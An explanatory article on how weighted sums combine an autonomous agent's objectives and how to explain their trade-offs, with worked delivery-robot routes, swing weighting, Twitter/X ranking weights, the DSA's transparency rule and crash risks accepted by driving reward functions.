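# Explaining an autonomous agent's trade-offs to non-experts through the weights on its objectives

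## Agents with several objectives and the weighted sum that combines them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within a task that people have set. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and the software that opens and closes a reservoir's gates. Most agents have several *objectives*, which are quantities they try to raise or lower, and these objectives conflict. Holding back water in a reservoir for irrigation raises the risk of a flood, and running a wind turbine for maximum power wears it out sooner. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) discusses both cases. The most common way to settle such a conflict is to multiply each objective by a fixed number, its *weight*, add up the results and have the agent pick the course of action with the best total.

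The arithmetic is simple, but the resulting behaviour can be hard to follow. A robot that takes the long way round a building may have a fault, or it may be following weights that nobody in the building would have chosen. Work on showing people such trade-offs comes from multi-objective decision-making, from explainable planning, which studies how to justify the plans a program computes, and from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The literature is young, and *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) still describes explanation methods for reinforcement learning with several objectives as scarce.

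### A delivery robot and its plans

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a robot that delivers packages inside a building with public, semi-private and private areas. The robot should arrive soon, avoid collisions and stay out of private rooms. At the higher of its two speeds, it may hit something on any stretch with obstacles, with a probability that depends on their density. A direct route through people's offices saves time but intrudes on their privacy, while driving slowly prevents collisions but makes the package late.

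A planner, the program that works out what the robot should do, often represents such a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP lists the states the robot can be in (here a location and a speed) and the actions available in each, such as driving to a neighbouring location or changing speed. It also gives the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the cost of each step. With several objectives, the cost is a list with one number for each objective, such as seconds, expected collisions and points for intrusion. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state. "Plan" is a simpler word for a policy that amounts to a single route.

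A policy's *value vector* contains the expected total for each objective, which is its sum from start to goal averaged over chance events. These totals need not share a unit. Time has a standard unit and collisions can be counted, but intrusiveness has no natural measure. The robot's designer assigns penalties to different kinds of area, and Sukkerd and colleagues concede that a sum of such penalties has no well-defined meaning. They prefer to tell users how many locations on the route the robot enters intrusively.

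### Two routes and their totals

*Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to a map with five locations, small enough to work through by hand. The robot starts at location 1 and has to reach location 5. It drives at a constant speed, so distance can stand for time.

One route runs through locations 2 and 3. Its three segments have lengths 1, 1 and 1.414, for a total of 3.414. Obstacles partly block one segment, which gives an expected collision cost of 1. Location 2 is private (2 points) and location 3 is semi-private (1 point), so the route scores 3 for intrusiveness. The other route runs through location 4 and is longer, at 1 + 3 = 4. Obstacles fully block one of its segments, which gives a collision cost of 2, but the route disturbs nobody, so it scores 0 for intrusiveness.

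The value vectors are thus (3.414, 1, 3) and (4, 2, 0). The first route is better on time and collisions, and the second is better on privacy. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If these are the only two routes, both are Pareto-optimal. A third route with value vector (4, 2, 3) would not be, since either of the first two would be better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. The value vectors of all the Pareto-optimal plans make up the *Pareto front*. Comparing plans objective by objective can rule out the others, but it gives the robot no way to choose among the Pareto-optimal ones.

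For that it needs a *scalarisation*, a rule that turns several objective values into one number. The weighted sum is the usual rule:

*C* = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + *w*₃*J*₃

Here *J*₁, *J*₂ and *J*₃ are the plan's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and the *w*'s are their weights. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest total cost *C*.

Wohlrab and colleagues use a version of the sum in which higher is better. They divide each cost by the largest cost that either route incurs on that objective (4 for time, 2 for collisions, 3 for intrusiveness) and subtract the ratio from 1. A route then scores 0 on an objective if its cost is the largest on the map, and 1 if its cost is zero. They also make the weights add up to 1. With a third of the weight on each objective, the sums are as follows.

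| | Cost via 2 and 3 | Score via 2 and 3 | Cost via 4 | Score via 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 3.414 | 0.147 | 4 | 0 |
| Collisions | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Intrusiveness | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.215 | | 0.333 |

The robot goes through location 4, although that route is slower and has twice the collision cost of the other. It scores zero on both of those objectives, so its winning total comes entirely from privacy. This is an odd result when the three objectives have equal weights. It depends on the divisors used to rescale the objectives, and different divisors could have reversed the choice under the same weights.

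A user cannot see any of this in the totals, 0.215 and 0.333. A plan would also total 0.333 if it scored perfectly on time and zero on everything else, or if it scored a third on each objective. The gap between the totals, about 0.118, is a gain of 0.333 on privacy minus losses of 0.049 on time and 0.167 on collisions. A user who sees only the gap cannot work out those three figures, which she would need to decide whether she agrees with the trade-off.

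Hayes and colleagues make the same complaint, using the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot keeps only a single value and is asked why it did not swerve, it can only answer that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. If it kept its objectives separate, it might answer that swerving would have reduced the risk to the vase to almost nothing but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then disagree in two ways. She may think the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is an error in its predictions. Or she may accept the estimate but think so small a risk of a harmless bump is worth taking to save the vase, in which case the fault is in how the robot traded one objective against the other. These faults need different repairs, and the owner can't tell from the single value which repair to make.

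### Why designers use weighted sums anyway

Much of the reason is that most algorithms for planning and learning optimise one number. A scalarisation makes any two plans comparable, so the standard methods apply. A weighted sum has the further advantage that the weighted cost of a whole route is the sum of the weighted costs of its steps, so a planner can add up the cost step by step. Non-linear rules generally lack this property. In some problems a weighted sum is also the correct rule. Hayes and colleagues give the example of objectives that are quantities of goods to buy and sell on an open market, where the weights are the prices.

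Elsewhere, designers mostly find weights by trial. They guess a set, run the agent and adjust the weights based on what it does. Using a weighted sum can rule out good plans that no weights would select, and critics object that fixing weights in advance puts engineers in charge of other people's priorities, but the weighted sum is still in everyday use. *CRED* (2026), a study of how robots can learn what people prefer, includes a robot navigation task whose reference formula weights path length at −1, distance over grass at −2, distance over asphalt at −5 and distance over paved ground or concrete at −0.1.

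In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants used trial and error to tune the weights for the same simulated task, landing a small spacecraft. Their final values differed widely, especially for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings, so a published weight may depend a good deal on who tuned it.

### Who needs an explanation

Several kinds of people might want these trade-offs explained. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The finished version is IEEE 7001-2021, as listed in IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The draft separates two non-expert groups (end users and the wider public) from three expert groups (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses). For self-driving cars, *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*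 (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) includes passengers, occupants who can take over the driving, pedestrians (with a separate entry for those with reduced mobility) and other people on the road among the end users. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) adds remote operators who assist or drive the car.

The delivery robot's counterpart to a passenger is the person who sends the package. She wants to know whether the robot's plan fits her priorities. In an experiment built around this question, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each participant a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and asked whether the robot's proposed plan was the best available for someone with those prices. Participants could not answer from the plan's own figures alone, because the answer depends on the routes the robot rejected.

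The robot's day-to-day supervisor has a different problem, which is to predict what it will do next. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this need with a care robot whose user might ask "what would you do if I fell down?" The answers to such questions let the user gradually learn how the robot behaves, including in situations that have not yet come up. The supervisor of a delivery robot would ask about a blocked corridor, or about a meeting in the room it usually crosses.

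The people whose rooms the robot drives through did not send the package or choose the weights, and they are likely to want a change. The closest the law has come to their position is a case about credit scoring. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The case concerned personal data and does not settle what a robot's owner owes an office worker. But an explanation has to do more to support a right to challenge a decision than a right to be informed of it, and the same difference applies to people whose rooms the robot drives through.

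A more detailed explanation is not always better. Operators and accident investigators may want a very specific account for auditing and debugging, but *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) begins by questioning whether passengers benefit from the same level of detail.

### Disclosing weights, explaining a choice, explaining behaviour

The easiest option is to disclose the weights to all these people, that is, to state the numbers in the formula. In the two-route example, each of the three weights is a third. Specialists commonly read such numbers as statements of importance. Wohlrab and colleagues introduce the weights in those terms, and Rajapakse and colleagues describe weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as giving both objectives the same importance. A lay reader who read the weights this way would expect a compromise and would be surprised to see the robot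 take the route that is worse on two of the three objectives.

Professionals also have trouble with these formulas. Participants in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) chose between reward functions, the formulas that score a learning agent's behaviour. Most (73%) preferred to see the function together with a picture of the behaviour it produced and a score for how well it agreed with a given ranking of behaviours. One described having to "look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Similarly, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the European court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, but that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

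Disclosing a trade-off also requires that somebody has written it down. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tested fourteen planning agents that can question a user before settling on a specification. At most 39% of any agent's final specifications contained a meaningful trade-off between two things that mattered to the user.

Explaining one choice means answering a question about a particular decision, often "why this rather than that?" For the delivery robot, the answer would be that the route through locations 2 and 3 was 0.586 shorter and had half the collision cost, but crossed a private room and a semi-private one. The sender can judge that answer, but the supervisor might wrongly conclude from it that the robot keeps out of other people's rooms whenever it can. If location 2 were public and the weights and divisors stayed the same, the short route would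 score 0.438 against 0.333 for the other route, and the robot would go through the semi-private room at location 3.

To prevent that mistake, an explanation has to cover the robot's behaviour across many situations. Researchers call this a *global* explanation and the account of a single decision a *local* one. Winfield and colleagues include both kinds in their levels of transparency for the end users of robots. Level 1 is a manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 turns the manual into an interactive simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if…?" A designer may supply one level without the others, so a robot can meet level 3 and still leave its supervisor unable to predict what it will do. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were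 beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods for both were emerging.

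## Why a weight does not measure importance

If the robot's owner announces that time, collisions and privacy each have a weight of a third, people in the building can't conclude that the three are equally important. Each weight multiplies a number whose size depends on the unit the designer uses for that objective and on any later rescaling.

### Units and differences

A smaller formula for the same robot puts a weight of 1 on each second of travel time and a weight of 50 on each expected collision, so collisions look fifty times as important as time. If the designer records time in minutes instead, every travel time becomes 60 times smaller, so she has to raise its weight to 60 to keep the robot on the same routes. Time now has the larger weight, although the robot behaves as it did before.

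This works for any weighted sum. Multiply an objective *J* by a positive number *c*, divide its weight *w* by the same *c*, and the product stays the same:

(*w*/*c*) × (*cJ*) = *wJ*

If a designer changes an objective's units and rescales its weight to match, every plan keeps the same total, so the agent still chooses the same plan. The designer could therefore put the weights in any order of size by choosing the units, without changing the agent's choice.

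Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves the order of the plans unchanged, since it multiplies every plan's total by that number. This is why Wohlrab and colleagues can make their weights add up to 1. Doing so doesn't affect the robot's choice, but it may lead a reader to mistake the weights for percentages of importance. Adding a constant to an objective doesn't change the order either, because it shifts every plan's total by the same amount.

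The choice between two plans depends on the difference between them on each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight. Suppose the weight is 1 for each second of travel time and 50 for each expected collision, and one route is 30 seconds faster while the other has 0.1 fewer expected collisions. The time saved counts for 30 and the collisions avoided count for 5, so the robot takes the faster route even though the weight on collisions is fifty times as large.

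### The two routes on another scale

The two routes from the previous section show how much the choice of scale can matter. When Wohlrab and colleagues divided each cost by the largest cost on that objective and weighted the objectives equally, the robot took the long route through location 4 instead of the short one through locations 2 and 3.

Another common convention is to stretch each objective between its best and worst value among the available plans:

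score = (worst − cost) / (worst − best)

The best plan on an objective then scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With only two routes, every score is either 0 or 1.

| | Best | Worst | Range | Short route's score | Long route's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 3.414 | 4 | 0.586 | 1 | 0 |
| Collisions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intrusiveness | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

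The robot now takes the short route and drives through the private room. The map, the costs and the stated weights are the same as before.

The effect of a weight depends on the number used to scale its objective. If the designer divides distance by its largest value, 4, a weight of one third amounts to 0.083 per unit of distance. Dividing by the range, 0.586, raises this to 0.569 per unit, nearly seven times as much. The same change doubles the weight per unit of collision cost, from 0.167 to 0.333. Intrusiveness stays at 0.111 per point because its best value is zero, so its range equals its largest value.

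To keep the robot's original behaviour on the new scale, the designer would have to set the weights to about 0.09 for time, 0.30 for collisions and 0.61 for privacy. These weights describe the same robot as the original weights of a third each. Yet people would probably call it even-handed if they saw only the equal weights, and say that it puts privacy first if they saw only the new ones.

Neither scale is the correct one. Scaling by the largest cost makes a saving of 0.586 in distance look small, which seems reasonable, as it is only 15% of the journey. Scaling from best to worst treats that 15% as equal to keeping out of people's rooms altogether, which few people would accept. It also makes the meaning of the weights depend on which routes are open. Suppose that a third route opens with a length of 10, a collision cost of 5 and an intrusiveness of 3. It is no better than the short route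 on any objective and worse on two, so the robot will never take it. But it widens the ranges for time and collisions, and the long route's scores on those objectives rise from 0 to 0.91 and 0.75. With equal weights, the long route now beats the short one by 0.89 to 0.67, so the robot's choice between them has changed because of a route it will never take.

### Swing weighting

Decision analysis, which helps people choose between options with several merits and drawbacks, has long had a way to tie an objective's weight to the range of values the objective can take. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, distinguishes two kinds of weight. An *importance weight* reflects how important a person finds one objective compared with the others. A *swing weight* reflects how much she values moving from the worst to the best value on that objective, compared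 with the same move on the others.

The usual procedure for setting weights starts from an imaginary option that is worst on every objective. The person picks the one objective she would most like to move from worst to best and gives that move 100 points. She then rates the other moves against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get the weights.

On the robot's map, the imaginary route has a length of 4, a collision cost of 2 and an intrusiveness of 3. Suppose the sender would most like to halve the collision cost, and gives that 100 points. She gives 80 points to keeping the robot out of the private and semi-private rooms, and 10 to shortening the trip by 0.586. Her weights are then 0.05 for time, 0.53 for collisions and 0.42 for privacy. The short route scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.42.

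These weights are for the best-to-worst scale. If the robot's software divides by the largest cost instead, the designer has to convert them, and the same preferences become about 0.20 for time, 0.57 for collisions and 0.23 for privacy. The sender seems to value privacy eight times as much as time under the original weights, but only slightly more under the converted ones. Asking her "how important is privacy to you?" can't settle which set to use, because the question doesn't specify how much privacy is at stake.

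### What people do when the range changes

In theory, a person's weight for an objective should grow and shrink with the objective's range. If the available flats differ in rent by £50 a month, rent should get a much smaller weight than if they differ by £500. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested whether people adjust their weights this way, and found that people mostly adjust them too little.

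Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of the outcomes and collected weights by two methods. In the direct ratio method, people state how much more important one attribute is than another. The regression procedure infers weights from their judgements of whole options. Under both methods, the weights changed less with the range than the theory requires, and the shortfall was greater when people stated ratios directly.

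Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of range sensitivity, which is 1 when people adjust their weights exactly as they should and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Monat, who collects results from this literature, reports values from 0.17 to 0.75 for their study, with a mean of 0.34.

Two years later, Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking in two experiments. Some of the weights came from direct questions about importance and some from swing questions. Others came from trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Monat's review gives these values of the index:

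| Method | Range sensitivity (1 = full adjustment) |
|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare differences in value across attributes. Questions about importance hardly prompt this comparison, while trade-off questions can't be answered without it. Even so, the trade-off questions gave values below 1. They also lead directly to the exchange rates calculated in the next section.

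Other experiments had mostly similar results. Monat describes a 1976 experiment in which Levin, Kim and Corry had college students judge other students by their mid-term and final exam grades. Widening or narrowing the reported range of grades did not affect the weights. Beattie and Baron found no range sensitivity in five of their six experiments. The exception used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, so participants had only the range they were shown to judge by. Goldstein, however, found that graduate students choosing between apartments adjusted their weights as the range of rents changed, though he did not measure whether they adjusted them enough.

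People may have a sensible reason for keeping their weights the same when the range of options changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, ran two experiments and concluded that people already have plausible ranges in mind when they judge importance. If so, someone who says that price is very important is thinking of what cars usually cost, and she sees no reason to revise her answer when the three cars on offer cost about the same. The error arises when an analyst or a program multiplies her answer by a score with a different range.

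Monat works through a case of this kind. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. She is choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord is the best of the three on everything except price. Scaled from best to worst on a range of 0 to 10, however, the $200 between the dearest and the cheapest car becomes the full ten points, and the Cavalier wins with 7.0 against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. (Monat's text has 0.3 for the Accord, but the scores and weights add up to 3.)

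A buyer who fully corrected for the range would cut the weight on price from 0.7 to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. Monat also lists the weights for a buyer with a range sensitivity of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weighting. That buyer would give price a weight of 0.507, and the Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94. So a buyer who answered swing questions as well as Fischer's participants did could still choose the wrong car. However, Monat built the example to make such an error likely and accepts that low sensitivity often does not change the final choice.

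Researchers disagree about the remedy. According to Monat, *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993), a review of this research, concluded that analysts should avoid methods that rely on judgements of importance. Monat would rather keep the importance question and change the scale. The end points of what he calls a *global* scale come from the person's own sense of what is very good and very bad, whatever is on offer. If a buyer regards $4,000 as an excellent price for a television and $6,000 as a terrible one, sets at $5,050 and $5,200 score 4.75 and 4.0 out of 10. A scale that runs from the best available option to the worst would give them 10 and 0.

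This fits Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's account of what people have in mind. It fits less well with von Nitzsch and Weber's finding that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on ranges the experimenters supplied. Swing questions work on a global scale, because that scale also has a worst and a best end, and the weight multiplies the whole distance between them. Monat also doubts that anyone should combine swing weights with a global scale, because this seems to correct for the range twice, but the algebra doesn't imply that.

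Fixed end points help a robot in practice because a useless new corridor can no longer reverse its choice between two other routes. The owner would have to publish the end points together with the weights. These experiments asked people to produce weights, which is a different task from reading someone else's. Studies that tell users an agent's reward weights are closer to the reading task. Still, if people mean something general by importance when they state a weight, they will probably read a published weight the same way.

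### Objectives that overlap

Even with sensible scales, the weights can give a false picture if two objectives measure partly the same thing. Suppose that the robot's designer adds battery use to the formula as a fourth objective and gives all four a weight of a quarter. At constant speed, battery use rises in proportion to distance, and so does travel time. If *J*₂ is always *k* times *J*₁, then

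*w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ = (*w*₁ + *kw*₂)*J*₁

and the formula really contains one objective with a combined weight. On the best-to-worst scale, distance now has half of the total weight, though no entry in the list is above a quarter. The short route's lead grows from 2/3 against 1/3 to 3/4 against 1/4, without anyone having decided that distance should matter more.

The navigation formula in *CRED*, mentioned in the previous section, may contain a similar overlap, because it gives path length a weight of −1 alongside the weights of −5 for asphalt and −0.1 for paving. If all three use the same unit and path length includes every surface, each metre of asphalt lowers the score by 6 and each metre of paving lowers it by 1.1. Asphalt is then about five and a half times as bad as paving, rather than the fifty times that comparing their weights alone would give.

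Objectives can also favour the same option without measuring the same thing. Time and collisions are separate concerns, but both favour the short route on the two-route map, and with best-to-worst scaling this is the only reason it wins 2/3 to 1/3. On another map, the quick route might have the obstacles, and the two objectives would then favour different routes. A designer who had merged them because they agreed on the first map would then run into problems.

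### The weights Twitter published

In 2023, Twitter became one of the few companies to publish the weights in a formula that affects the public. Its ranking program uses a weighted sum to choose posts for millions of people. Though the program is not a robot, the published list shows how well such a disclosure works for lay readers.

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains the formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each user and post, machine-learned models predict the probability of several actions, such as a like or a reply. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products, and posts with higher sums appear higher in the feed. Twitter adjusted the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it had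 to publish them in a separate file, which it had already revised once by the time Narayanan wrote.

The table gives the revised 2023 weights, which the software vendor PostEverywhere attributes to Twitter's documentation. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the same values for likes, retweets and replies. The table places the 2023 weights beside those that X (formerly Twitter) released in August 2026, according to Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

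| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested", muting, blocking | −74 (one combined weight) | −43.2, −58.8, −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Readers soon took the weights as measures of what each action was worth. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, took the list before its revision at face value and equated one reply with 27 retweets. Social Media Today described the 2023 weights as scores out of 100, but a weight of −369 falls outside that scale.

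The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and the largest weights are on events that rarely happen. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 4% chance of liking another, and her chances of reporting them are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. Under the 2023 weights, the difference in likes adds 0.03 to the gap between the two posts' scores, while the difference in reports changes it by less than 0.002. Likes matter about sixteen times as much in that comparison, though the weight on reports is 738 times as large. If the chance of a report were 1 in 1,000 for one of the posts, the report term would be −0.37 and would outweigh all the other terms. The weight on reports is therefore decisive for a small number of posts and nearly irrelevant for the rest, and the list of weights doesn't show how many posts are in each group.

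An interaction with a large weight can contribute a lot to a total score even if it is rare. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein, collected the feeds of 715 American users recruited in autumn 2024. According to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026), replies made up 6.8% of interactions but had up to 27 times the weight of a like, which matches 13.5 divided by 0.5. As a rough calculation, 68 replies out of 1,000 interactions would add 918 to the total, and the other 932 interactions would add 466 if they were all likes, so replies would make up about two-thirds of the total.

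The list also leaves out what users reply to. In the study, users tended to like and retweet posts that agreed with their stated values and to reply to posts that contradicted them. The values in the posts the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.150 with the users' own values, compared with 0.302 for the accounts they had chosen to follow. Part of the effect of a large weight on replies was to show people posts that made them angry, even though the weight looks like a preference for conversation.

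The two reply weights in the 2023 list also overlap. A reply that the author engages with is still a reply, so as the list is worded, it counts under both, for a total weight of 88.5.

X has published more since then. It released code for a new ranking system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, and the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's claim that outside researchers with early access trained and ran the scoring model themselves. If that is true, it partly answers Narayanan's 2023 objection that outsiders could not work out why a given post reached a given user without the trained models.

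The new release also includes warnings against misreading the weights. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, a comment beside the weights explains that they partly make up for how common each action is, so a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. Another, longer comment disputes the widespread claim that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The title of Antipov's article nevertheless means "copying a link is worth 40 times a like".

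People who know the system can also describe it in misleading ways. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying the company had since given its reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. In JOPR's reading of the code, the change adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other. The resulting weight of 20 is four times the usual one, and the change applies only to the reply term.

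### What European law requires

X published its weights by choice, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose some information about how they rank content. Under Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform that uses a recommender system must set out its "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language, along with any options users have to change or influence them. It must explain why it suggests certain information to the user, including at least the most significant criteria for determining what the user sees and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

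The article requires platforms to give reasons, but not numbers. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, reads it as not requiring platforms to disclose every parameter. Verfassungsblog (2023) described the rule as some progress but said its value to users would depend on how it is interpreted and put into practice.

"Relative importance" could mean the size of the weights or how far each criterion changes what people see. Under the first reading, a platform could rank reports far above likes and give a good reason for doing so, but its users would come away with a wrong idea of what usually orders their feeds. Under the second, the platform would have to measure how much the predicted probabilities vary from post to post and multiply that variation by the weights. This would tell users more, and the platform could do it without publishing the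 weights.

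## Reading weights as exchange rates

With the scaling removed, the ratio of two weights gives the *exchange rate* between their objectives, which is how much of one the agent will give up to gain a unit of the other. Unlike the size of a single weight, this ratio does not depend on the designer's choice of units and scale.

### From weights to rates

Suppose a robot minimizes a weighted sum of two objectives, *J*₁ and *J*₂, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. If *J*₂ rises by one unit, the sum rises by *w*₂. To offset this, *J*₁ has to fall by *w*₂/*w*₁. One unit of *J*₂ is therefore worth *w*₂/*w*₁ units of *J*₁.

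With a weight of 1 per second and 50 per expected collision, a collision is worth 50 seconds. If time is recorded in minutes and its weight is raised to 60, a collision is worth 50/60 of a minute, which is still 50 seconds.

If the formula rescales its objectives, readers have to divide each weight by the number that scales its objective before they can read the weights as exchange rates. On the two-route map, the divisors that Wohlrab and colleagues use turn equal weights of a third into 1/12 per unit of distance, 1/6 per unit of collision cost and 1/9 per point of intrusiveness. One unit of collision cost is then worth 2 units of distance, and one point of intrusiveness is worth 1.33 units of distance.

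These two rates are enough to explain the robot's choice. The short route saves 0.586 units of distance and one unit of collision cost, together worth 2.59 units of distance. It also adds three points of intrusiveness, worth 4 units of distance. So the robot could tell the sender: "The short route would have saved the equivalent of 2.59 units of distance, but disturbing people on the way counts as 4, so I took the long one."

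The rates also translate into detours that people in the building can picture. A private room scores 2 points, so the robot will detour up to 2.67 units to avoid one. It will detour up to 1.33 units to avoid a semi-private room and up to 2 units to avoid a partly blocked segment. An office worker can say whether a detour of 2.67 units is too short, but she could hardly say whether a weight of a third is too low.

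Two robots with the same published weights can also have different exchange rates. If the designer rescales each objective to run from its best value to its worst and keeps the equal weights, a unit of collision cost is worth only 0.586 units of distance and a point of intrusiveness only 0.195. The short route now saves 1.17 units of distance and adds a penalty worth 0.59, so the robot takes it. Conversely, the weights of 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61 from the previous section give the same rates as the original robot's, apart from rounding.

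When one objective is a risk, the rate shows how much risk the agent will accept. A robot that treats a collision as being as bad as a 50-second delay will accept an extra 2% chance of a collision to save one second. Most people have no firm view on whether 2% per second is reasonable, but they can compare the result with how often human drivers crash.

### The crash risk that a reward function accepts

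In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues made this comparison for self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning. A car's reward function gives it points at every step, and the sum of those points is the trip's score.

The test uses three imaginary trips. In the first, the car reaches its destination, for a score of *S*. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway, for a score of *C*. In the third, it never leaves its parking space, for a score of *I*. If the car crashes with probability *p* whenever it sets out, the expected score of setting out is (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC*. Setting this equal to *I* gives

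*p* = (*S* − *I*) / (*S* − *C*)

This is the *indifference point*, the crash risk at which the reward function rates driving and staying put as equal. A car that crashes less often than this scores better by driving, and one that crashes more often scores better by staying parked. (Knox and colleagues use *p* for the chance of success, which is 1 minus the *p* used here.)

The simplest of the reward functions they tested comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points if it collides, and gains 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and the simulation stops after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The scores are then:

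- success: *S* = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: *C* = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put: *I* = −100 × 0.01 = −1

So *p* = 1.8/10.9 = 0.165, and the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six.

Knox and colleagues convert this into the distance the car drives per collision. At the indifference point, the car completes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, successful crossings for each collision, and it covers half a crossing before colliding. They estimate a crossing at six lane widths, about 0.02 km, so the car drives (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02, or about 0.11 km, per collision.

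The figure is so low because of the exchange rate between collisions and waiting. The agent loses 10 points for a collision and 0.05 points for each second it waits, so a collision is only as bad as 200 seconds of waiting.

The accepted risk also depends on numbers that are not weights, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues raised the limit to 60 seconds for intersections where something blocks the car's view. If everything else stayed the same, staying put would score −3 instead of −1, and the accepted crash risk would rise from 16.5% to about 35%. A reader who saw only the three numbers in the reward function could not know this.

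### Nine reward functions compared with human drivers

Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began. They picked 10 arbitrarily for close study. Only one of these fully described its reward function and the settings around it, so they wrote to the authors for missing details. They could apply the test to nine of the publications. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible.

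The table gives the scores that Knox and colleagues calculated. Each reward function has its own scale, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Staying put | Success | Km per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection (Isele) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving in a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
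| CARLA simulator's driving task | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| City driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | none |
| City driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | none |
| City driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |

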